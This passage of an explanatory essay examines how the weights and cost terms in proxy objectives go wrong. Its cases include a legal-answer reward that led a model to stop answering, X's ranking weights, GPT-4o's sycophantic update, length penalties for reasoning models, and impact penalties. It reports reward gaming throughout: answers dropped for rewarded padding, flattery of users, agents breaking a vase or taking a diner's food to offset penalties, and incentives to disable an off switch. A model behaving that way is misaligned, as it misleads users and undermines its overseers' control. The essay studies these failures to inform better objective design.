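p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 1, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. With k = 9, it should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. A designer may want that for medical dosages, but a model that is usually 80% sure would hardly ever answer.

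A model may also stop answering because the reward gives too little weight to correctness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored the answer and paid for how much the response resembled legal writing:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

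Each feature is measured relative to the original model's responses. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a correctness score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but they never trained on it. Declining to answer therefore carried no penalty and left more space for rewarded text.

| On 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, counting no answer as wrong | 50.0% | 7.2% |
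| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. The higher accuracy on the remaining answers means little, because there were only about 35 of them.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but they acknowledge a simpler explanation. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and averaged 250 in the second half of training. Since the answer came at the end, the limit may have cut it off. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned to avoid answering, but they haven't done this. In either case, the reward favored longer responses and gave no weight to reaching an answer.

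Sahoo and Shenk also estimate how much weight correctness would need. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under the reward, while typical responses late in training score about 1.0, so a short correct answer can compete only if correctness has a weight of at least 2. This figure assumes the answer is certain to be right. A model that is right 55.6% of the time has an expected correctness score of only 0.11, so its short answers would compete on average only at a weight of about 19. It would be easier to ask for the answer first and to stop rewarding extra length before a response reaches the limit, and they recommend both.

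### Weights in deployed systems

Social media companies face the same problem when they rank posts. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights in its ranking formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this the first such release by a major platform in his Knight First Amendment Institute article *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* A model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, and posts with higher totals appear higher in the feed.

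X, formerly Twitter, often changes its ranking weights. In the first published version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted as much as 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The *Engagement Weight Calculator* reproduces a version from the same year that gave 0.5 to a like and 13.5 to a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report. The 2026 weights listed by Social Media Today are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −31 for a block, −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

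*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the 2026 code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what users have already done. Dividing 234 by 0.5 therefore doesn't show that one report cancels 468 likes, despite a widely circulated claim that it does. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to have any effect. If the model predicts a 10% chance that a user will reply to a post, that adds 0.5 to the score, and a predicted 0.2% chance of a report would roughly cancel it. An infuriating post can thus keep a high score if it is likely to draw many replies and almost no reports.

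Some evidence suggests that replies had too much weight. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a study of 715 American users in autumn 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the feed showed them, and people often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that attract attention by making people angry. The company had since increased the weight on replies to friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He called the change a 15-fold boost, but the published code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, making it four times as large.

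If Bier is right, the fix worked by splitting the benefit term. A single weight on replies applies equally to conversation and quarrelling, so lowering it reduces both. Who wrote the post is a rough guide to which kind of reply is likely.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten posts chosen by the algorithm and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every post. The differences below are in standard deviations (SD) of the answers about the recent posts.

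| Algorithm's choices compared with recent posts | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this, political posts only | −0.18 |

Users said the ranking was slightly better than simple date order across all posts, but worse on political posts. The proxy thus roughly tracked their stated preferences overall, but an average would hide its failure on political posts.

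This audit compared the whole ranking system with chronological order, a month before the company published any weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Stated preferences also don't capture all of true utility. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side.

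A weight can also become wrong without anyone changing it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training had combined several reward signals, and that the update added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

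The optimum condition implies that adding a bonus to a proxy can weaken its cost term, even if the cost term itself doesn't change. If a designer adds a second bonus for time saved to the car's proxy, it becomes 2B − λC. This ranks speeds the same way as B − (λ/2)C, so the bonus halves the effective weight on fuel. With λ = 1, it raises the car's speed from 144 to 182 km/h and lowers true utility from 5 to −23. The user ratings added to GPT-4o's reward overlap with the reward it already had, though not exactly, and they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

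Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problem, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it used much the same measure as the new reward. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. The update also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

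### When a wrong weight does little harm

Many wrong weights reduce true utility only slightly. If the airport drive had no crash risk, so that V = B − C and the weight were the only possible error, the best achievable true utility would be 22.6. Half the right weight would give 20.4 and twice the right weight 20.7, a loss of less than a tenth in either case. The loss is small because V is nearly flat around its peak, and a modest error in the weight moves the proxy's optimum only a modest distance from that peak.

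Something similar happens when an optimizer divides a fixed budget between goods with diminishing returns. Let f₁, f₂ and so on be the shares of the budget spent on each good, adding up to 1. True utility is

V = Σ cᵢ log fᵢ

where cᵢ is how much good i matters and the cᵢ also add up to 1. The logarithm makes each extra pound worth less than the last. At the best division, moving a pound from one good to another gains nothing, so cᵢ/fᵢ must be the same for every good. Since both sets of numbers add up to 1, this means fᵢ = cᵢ: each good gets a share of the budget equal to its importance.

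Now suppose that the optimizer uses assumed weights aᵢ, which also add up to 1. It spends fᵢ = aᵢ, and the loss in true utility is

Σ cᵢ log cᵢ − Σ cᵢ log aᵢ = Σ cᵢ log(cᵢ/aᵢ)

The loss is the KL divergence of the true shares from the assumed ones. This is the average, across goods, of the logarithm of the true share divided by the assumed share, with goods weighted by their true shares. If the true weights add up to a total other than 1, the loss is that total times the divergence. The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares agree and grows slowly at first as they move apart.

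The table below shows the losses for two equally important goods. The last column gives the budget cut that would do the same harm if the budget were divided correctly.

| Assumed shares | Loss in true utility | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | none |
| 60% and 40% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 67% and 33% | 0.06 | 6% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.22 | 20% |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | 80% |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 2.76 | 94% |
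| 100% and 0% | infinite | total |

Giving one of two equally important goods twice the weight of the other wastes only 6% of the budget. Diminishing returns limit the loss, because the less the optimizer has spent on a good, the more the next pound spent on it adds to the proxy. But if a valued good has a weight of zero, the optimizer spends nothing on it, and the loss is infinite.

The infinity comes from the logarithm, which makes having none of a good infinitely bad. That is reasonable for food or oxygen but not for most goods. The small losses at the top of the table also depend on the model's assumptions. With constant returns, the optimizer would put the whole budget into the good with the highest assumed weight, so an error just large enough to change which good ranks first would move all the money. The model also has no omitted harms, which is why even its 80/20 error looks mild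 compared with the car at 229 km/h.

### A limit on cost instead of a weight

If a designer can't say what a litre of fuel is worth, it may be easier to say how many litres are acceptable. Constrained reinforcement learning takes this approach. In the standard version, which Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, use as their starting point, the task is to

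maximize E[B] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where E is the average over runs and d is the limit. Huang and colleagues' humanoid robot, which had a cap on energy use instead of a penalty, is one example.

The weight doesn't disappear. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximize

E[B] − λ(E[C] − d)

and adjust λ along the way, raising it when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when there is room to spare. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out what happens when λ stays fixed. The term λd is then a constant that no choice of behaviour can change, so the problem is the same as maximizing B − λC.

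The method adds the automatic adjustment. Filippini (2026), in *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization*, points out that engineers typically choose penalty weights by hand, although the learned behaviour depends critically on them and the right balance may change over time. Filippini proposes having a separate learning process choose the weights. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and removes the benefit term. The designer describes a robot's entire task as a set of limits, and the training procedure finds the weights between them.

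A limit can also produce behaviour that no fixed weight can. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. This can happen when, for instance, a robot must spend at least 40% of its time at each of two stations. If one station has the higher weight, the robot stays there all day. If the weights are equal, every division of its time scores the same, so the reward does not favour meeting the requirement. The paper's method keeps changing the weights while the robot works and includes their current values in what the robot observes. When the robot neglects a station, that station's weight rises and the robot moves there.

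A limit on average cost allows some runs to go far over it as long as others stay well under. Jiang and colleagues instead keep a running total of each run's cost and penalize only the runs that exceed the limit. They prove that a large enough weight on this penalty ensures the best policy meets the average limit, and that an infinite weight rules out any run that exceeds it. High weights can make the policy too cautious, so during training their method cuts the weight by 5% whenever recent runs have all stayed within the limit, down to a set minimum.

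Critics can reply that this moves the difficulty from choosing the weight to choosing the limit. In the airport drive, a limit of 8 litres, which corresponds to a weight of about 2, produces a speed of about 115 km/h and a true utility of 13.7. A limit of 20 litres, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.5, produces about 183 km/h and a true utility of about −24. The method doesn't determine which limit is right. A limit is easier to set than a weight when it comes from outside, such as the capacity of a battery or a legal maximum, but not when the designer has to work out how much harm is acceptable. Neither approach accounts for a cost the designer never thought of.

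Moskovitz and colleagues applied constraints to training chatbots on human preferences, aiming to stop raising the reward model's score at the "proxy point", beyond which higher scores no longer mean better answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how its experiments located this point for a version of the method. The researchers trained chatbots to maximize the reward model's score with no KL penalty and compared the results with the scores of a "gold" model, which stood in for true preferences. They repeated this several times and used the most conservative value as the limit. This procedure requires a trusted measure of true utility, but the designer used a proxy because no such measure was available.

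## How measured cost can fall while true cost does not

The cost term is also a proxy. Each unit reduction in the measured cost C raises U by λ, whether or not the true cost C∗ also falls, so the term rewards lowering only the measurement as much as it rewards lowering the true cost.

In the airport drive, the designer measured fuel perfectly. Suppose that the designer instead compares the level in the tank at departure and on arrival. The car then has three ways to lower C without making the trip any better:

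- **Moving the cost.** A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery, which the fuel gauge ignores. The owner pays for that energy on the electricity bill. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested proxies with this kind of gap, which cover only part of the area that matters.
- **Replacing the cost.** Tailgating really does save fuel, but it adds danger that U doesn't count.
- **Cancelling the measurement.** The car can stop for petrol just before the airport and arrive with a full tank.

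Moving and cancelling push C below C∗. Replacing leaves C accurate and raises the omitted cost H.

At 144 km/h the trip uses 12.4 litres, and a five-minute petrol stop removes all of them from the measure. U rises from 22.6 to 30, while true utility falls from 5.4 to about 0.4. The optimizer would then go faster, because measured fuel is zero at every speed and nothing else in U penalizes speed. If the car can reach 200 km/h, U rises to 37 and true utility drops to about −51.

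### What a length penalty cuts

Length penalties for reasoning models are a well-documented case of replacement. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), what matters in practice is how long users wait for an answer. But waiting time depends on the hardware, the software and the size of the model, so most researchers count tokens instead. Token counts are also used as a proxy for computing cost and for padding, such as rechecking a correct sum.

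For a given model, fewer tokens mean less computing, so the token count measures that cost fairly accurately. But it doesn't show whether the tokens were padding or useful work. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this ambiguity in a model that generates queries to match a user's intent. A short response may be concise because the intent is obvious, or the model may have guessed a popular query without using the input. A long response may be redundant, or it may contain a necessary inference.

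The standard reward tries to protect useful work by paying only for correct answers:

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

L is the length in tokens and γ is a small weight. Whether this protects long correct answers depends on how training uses the reward. GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of answers to each question, then makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

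Suppose a model gives eight answers to a hard question, with γ = 0.0001. Six are wrong and earn 0, one is correct in 2,000 tokens and earns 0.8, and one is correct in 9,000 tokens and earns 0.1. The average is 0.1125, so the longer correct answer scores below average and training discourages it. If the shorter one was a lucky guess, training teaches the model to guess.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, trace part of this to the wrong answers in the average. If p is the share of correct answers and L̄ is their average length, a correct answer's reward exceeds the group's average by

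(1 − p) − γ(L − pL̄)

The formula compares L with pL̄, which in the example is 1,375 tokens, although the correct answers average 5,500. A comparison with 5,500 would give the longer answer a score of +0.4 instead of −0.0125. The problem arises only when correct answers differ in length, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the penalty if all the correct answers are equally long. Peng and colleagues also object that a fixed γ is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones.

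They trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 2,470 competition problems. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on four mathematics tests, from easiest to hardest. (The runs without a penalty used RLOO, a closely related algorithm.)

| Test | No length penalty | Standard penalty | Repaired penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 85.1%, 1,921 | 76.1%, 421 | 85.0%, 1,211 |
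| MATH-500 | 86.1%, 4,166 | 84.3%, 3,069 | 86.2%, 3,248 |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1%, 6,953 | 74.5%, 5,336 | 76.3%, 5,556 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 26.5%, 9,616 |

The standard penalty lowered accuracy on every test, but not quite in the pattern the theory predicts. The loss was by far the largest on grade-school problems, where the penalty was expected to be too lenient. A second model lost 10 points on these problems, with answers cut to 224 tokens. The loss on AIME 2025 was small by comparison, at about 8 of 480 answers. Accuracy on easy questions probably fell because very short answers to them are still right often enough to earn a high reward.

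The repair compares a correct answer's length only with other correct answers, and it multiplies the penalty by the share of answers that were correct, so hard questions get a lighter penalty. The second change seems to matter more for accuracy on hard problems. Removing it lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%, while removing the first lowered accuracy only to 25.4%, though answers were longer.

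Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, also found damage on easier problems. An earlier method that penalizes only correct answers matched ordinary training on AIME 2024, at about 41%, but scored 60.5% on MATH-500 against 87.2%. Li and colleagues blame additive penalties, R − λL, which offer a reward for brevity whether or not the answer is any good. Every weight they tried led to rapid shortening and worse results. Their alternative multiplies the two terms:

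reward = R × 1/(1 + αL/L̄)

Here R is the task reward and L̄ is the average length of the whole group. An answer with zero task reward now gets no credit for being short. This reward raised accuracy to 44.0% on AIME 2024 while cutting tokens by about a third, and to 88.7% on MATH-500 while cutting them by more than half.

Multiplication can't fully explain the improvement, because the standard reward is also a product, R times (1 − γL), where R is 1 or 0. On questions with definite answers, the improvement must come instead from measuring length against the group's average and setting α so that the penalty rarely outweighs a good answer. Multiplication matters more where R is a graded score, as in chatbot training, because "penalize only correct answers" has no clear meaning there.

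### Penalizing wrong answers for length

Wrong answers also use computing power, so some rewards penalize their length too. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested a range of designs on Qwen3-1.7B, another small model. It counted a run as collapsed if average reasoning length on MATH-500 fell below 500 tokens and accuracy stayed at least 5% below its peak for 200 training steps. All eight designs with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six that gave wrong answers no length signal or used a simple threshold. The simplest penalty subtracted 0.3 times the share of the token limit that an answer used, whether the answer was right or wrong. By step 1,200, it had cut average length from 5,553 tokens to 561 and accuracy from 88.8% to 68.0%.

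The comparison within groups may again explain this. When every answer to a question is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, so training can reinforce only brevity. Giving length a small weight doesn't reduce this effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two wrong answers have 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the shorter scores +1 and the longer −1, however small the weight.

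*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* goes further and argues that these scores grow without limit as the lengths converge. They can't, because no answer in a group of 16 can be more than about 3.9 standard deviations from the average. Steady pressure towards brevity could still explain the collapses.

The same paper concludes that even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers triggers collapse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Runs with weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 ended with accuracies between 61% and 67%. With a weight of zero, one run ended at 84.4% and another at 59.6%, so a single collapse at 0.01 is weak evidence that the weight caused it. The printed formula for these runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the reverse of the assumption behind the paper's explanation. The evidence against penalizing wrong answers therefore comes mainly from the other designs.

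The paper's repair, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. It measures their length against a budget based on recent correct answers and reduces the bonus whenever accuracy drops by more than two points. ACOER kept accuracy on MATH-500 at 88.4% while using 62% fewer tokens than the original model. Training on correctness alone cut tokens by 26%, so some of the reduction would have happened anyway. On the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, ACOER still lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 74.6%.

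A uniform length penalty doesn't always do serious harm, but its benefit can also be small. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), one such penalty reduced thinking tokens on AMC problems by 5.9% and lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 80.3%. The same paper suggests that one limit for all problems gives little useful guidance because the length of a correct answer varies with difficulty. Correct answers in its sample averaged about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones, and a single limit gave no training signal on about half the problems.

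### When extra length is free

Without a cost term, the opposite can happen. *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos without limiting it to a fixed set of words. The reward compared the model's list with human labels and ignored duplicates with the same meaning. An extra guess carried no penalty and might match another label, so the model learned to produce long lists of redundant words.

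Lian and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor that falls when the model lists more words (n) than the human labels contain (m). They tried three:

| Factor when n exceeds m | Three labels, six words | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |
| m/n | 0.50 | 67.79 |
| log m/log n | 0.61 | 68.05 |
| No penalty | 1.00 | 68.39 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, although the harshest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The score was highest without a penalty, but it has the same weakness as the reward, so a high score doesn't mean those answers were the best. The penalties worked here partly because the model output only emotion words, so it had no uncounted section where it could put the extra ones.

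*To Think or Not to Think* reports that direct length rewards can make models repeat themselves in cycles. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* warns that a model required to hit an exact token count can also get there by repeating itself. It recommends a one-sided limit, because staying under the limit has no value unless the answer is still good.

### Penalties for changing the world

A length penalty covers one known cost. An impact penalty grows with how much a machine changes the world and is meant to cover harms that nobody listed, so one measured cost would stand in for much of H. But change is only a proxy for harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it.

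Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed the objective

u − μR

where u is the task score, R is the impact and μ is its weight. Their baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on. One version of R describes each possible world by a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai:

R = max |P(w given on) − P(w given off)|

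This is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of values w. They also cap u, so that success at the task can't offset unlimited impact.

Measured impact can be low while real impact is large. Armstrong and Levinstein use this deliberately in an example where a laser must deflect an asteroid. One AI calculates the horizontal aim and another the vertical, and each evaluates its own impact by assuming the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser would miss, so each AI counts its impact as negligible, even though together they save the Earth. The same reasoning would apply to a harmful joint project, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn that several low-impact AIs could have a large combined impact.

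Later penalties measure lost options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state as a number between 0 and 1, which is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In the usual version, longer routes give lower values. Their penalty is

average over all states s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(now, s), 0)

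The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Breaking a vase puts every state in which that vase is intact out of reach. A simpler penalty measures only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases adds no more to the penalty than breaking one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and calculates how well it could pursue each of them after an action. With Qᵢ(a) as the best it could do on goal i after action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) as the best after doing nothing, the penalty is

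λ × Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

The extra goals can be random. Spilling paint interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will often stay able to pursue the one its designer intended. In one set of tests, five random goals were enough. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

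### How the baseline invites mischief

These penalties all compare the world with a baseline, and a poorly chosen baseline can give the agent an incentive to take the wrong action. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two conveyor belts. One carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt unless the agent takes it off, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for doing so. The other carries sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent should leave it alone.

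The details here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Each run lasts 20 steps. If the agent does nothing, the vase breaks at step 5, and the diner eats the sushi at step 5. If the agent saves the vase and then puts it back, the vase breaks at step 8. The penalty is 1 for each step at which the object's condition differs from the baseline. The third baseline in the table instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and adds a single penalty of 1 if the action changes what will happen to the object.

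| Baseline | Save vase and keep it | Save vase, then put it back | Leave sushi | Take sushi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | 50 | 37 | −16 | 0 |
| The world if the agent had never acted | 34 | 47 | 0 | −16 |
| The world if the agent skipped its latest action | 49 | 48 | 0 | −1 |

With the starting world as baseline, an eaten meal counts as damage, so the agent does better by taking the diner's food. In the second baseline the vase is broken, so the agent collects its reward for saving the vase and then breaks it to cancel the penalty, which is called offsetting here. With the third baseline, stepwise inaction, the agent does better by making the right choice in both scenes. It is penalized once, when it saves the vase, and breaking the vase later does not remove that penalty.

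Krakovna and colleagues found the same behaviour in trained agents. Impact penalties caused damage that agents without them mostly avoided. On a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the ideal, agents with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. Adding relative reachability with the starting baseline lowered the sushi score to 0. With the second baseline, the usual version of the penalty lowered the vase score to 0. The researchers tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result, so none of the other weights did better.

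Stepwise inaction fixed both problems, but its simplest form misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. The proposed remedy simulates the future after the action and after inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compares the results. Turner and colleagues' agent that learned without such simulations failed their off-switch test because it received only a small part of the penalty for staying on.

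Even with simulations, "doing nothing" can be a poor baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent drives a car along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such alternatives are hard to define for every task. Offsetting is also sometimes desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, but once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the open door, so leaving it open adds no penalty.

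*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) presents a later method that rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks, and compares this ability with what a baseline policy would have preserved. The method provably removes the incentive to interfere in environments without randomness, but the designer must still supply the baseline policy. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) judged the early results promising for some side effects but said important problems were unsolved. *Low impact agency* (2023) reports that even defining low impact was still difficult.

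### When lowering the measure lowers the cost

A cost term works well when it measures the cost itself. If a firm wants to spend less on electricity, it can subtract its electricity bill, because whatever lowers the bill saves the firm that money. The bill is a worse measure of broader costs. If the firm can switch to diesel generators, the bill is a worse measure of its total energy costs because it leaves out spending on diesel, and it is a still worse measure of pollution.

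An imperfect measure can also work if exploiting its flaws is harder than doing the job. The car's petrol stop was worthwhile only because it took five minutes. With a top speed of 200 km/h, a stop of more than about 19 minutes would no longer be worthwhile, and the car would return to 144 km/h even with the same gauge.

Designers can make evasion harder by measuring more of the places where a cost could go. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent with a length penalty on everything it wrote, including reasoning, ordinary text and instructions to its tools. Moving its reasoning from one of these to another would therefore save nothing. If n is the total number of tokens and N is a free allowance, a successful run earns

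1 if n ≤ N, and 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N

Failed runs score 0 at any length, and hidden software tests decide which runs succeed. Training also discards any task on which all attempts succeed or all fail, so length is never the only difference between attempts.

Kim and colleagues introduced the penalty in the third of five training rounds, after responses had been growing longer. It slowed that growth without noticeably reducing performance. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth, but each round also brought new tasks, so the improvement doesn't show what the penalty contributed. The penalty doesn't count text that the tools send back, although the agent uses computing power to read it, so measured cost can still fall while true cost does not.

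## Costs the objective leaves out

Measuring every listed cost perfectly does not protect a designer against a cost missing from the list. The missing cost is H in the gap formula, and its omission was the only flaw in the airport drive. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) asked when such an omission makes optimization harmful regardless of the optimizer's method. Their answer depends mainly on the fact that the things people value compete for limited resources.

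### A world with limited resources

Their model describes the state of the world by L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and people want more of each. A harm fits in once its sign is reversed, so that danger becomes safety. True utility V rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ, the least of it there can be. Resources limit how much of everything the world can hold at once:

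R(s) ≤ 0

R is continuous and rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of the allowance.

The designer gives a robot a proxy U that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of them. B − λC is such a proxy, with B and −C as its attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that the robot changes the world gradually, stays within the resource limit, and eventually maximizes the proxy.

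Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot has settled at a state where an unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower k slightly. The proxy doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on k. R falls, which frees some resources.
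3. Because R is continuous, the freed resources are enough to raise some mentioned attribute j by a small amount.
4. The proxy rises with j, so this new state scores higher. The robot had therefore not reached the proxy's maximum.

Under these assumptions, the outcome that Russell said happens "often" always happens. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) points out that the proof never uses true utility. It therefore also covers a proxy whose attributes have no value of their own and only correlate with something valuable.

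The proof assumes that attributes can readily be traded for one another, which isn't true of the airport drive. At 144 km/h the drive could still be made more dangerous, but only by going faster, and the extra fuel would outweigh the time saved. The theorem's reasoning applies once the car can also tailgate, which saves fuel but reduces safety.

### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100 because users have limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only revenue and quality in the proxy.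 The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. As it optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designer could have chosen.

The starting values in the table below are invented. The optimizer raises revenue and quality equally, and it does not change the other two attributes until it needs their resources.

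| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy, U | True utility, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| True utility peaks | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| True utility is back where it started | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Proxy peaks | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility keeps rising for a while after spare resources run out, because the gains in revenue and quality outweigh the losses in diversity and well-being. It then falls by nearly 2 points as the proxy rises by its last 0.14 points.

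### When the harm has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their first theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. The condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have true utility of at least m, ignoring the lower bounds on attributes. This set must be compact for every m, however low, which in this kind of space means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In their looser description, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

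If the condition holds, then for any m, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, there is a threshold such that if the attribute can fall below it, maximizing the proxy eventually brings true utility down to m or lower. Because m can be any value, the loss of utility can be arbitrarily large. The converse also holds, so if the condition fails, not every incomplete proxy can cause such losses.

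The argument for the harmful direction starts from a state t that has the best proxy score among all states with true utility of at least m. Such a state exists because a continuous proxy reaches a maximum on a compact set. If the omitted attribute has room to fall at t, lowering it frees resources to raise a mentioned one, which gives a state with a higher proxy score than t. An optimizer that pushes the proxy to its maximum must therefore go past t's score, and every state that scores higher than t has true utility below m.

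Diminishing returns are what usually make the condition hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true utility gained per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity = (slope of V with respect to sᵢ) / (slope of R with respect to sᵢ)

They prove that the condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never rises and eventually approaches zero. The proof assumes that V and R are both sums of separate terms for each attribute and that no attribute ever becomes almost free.

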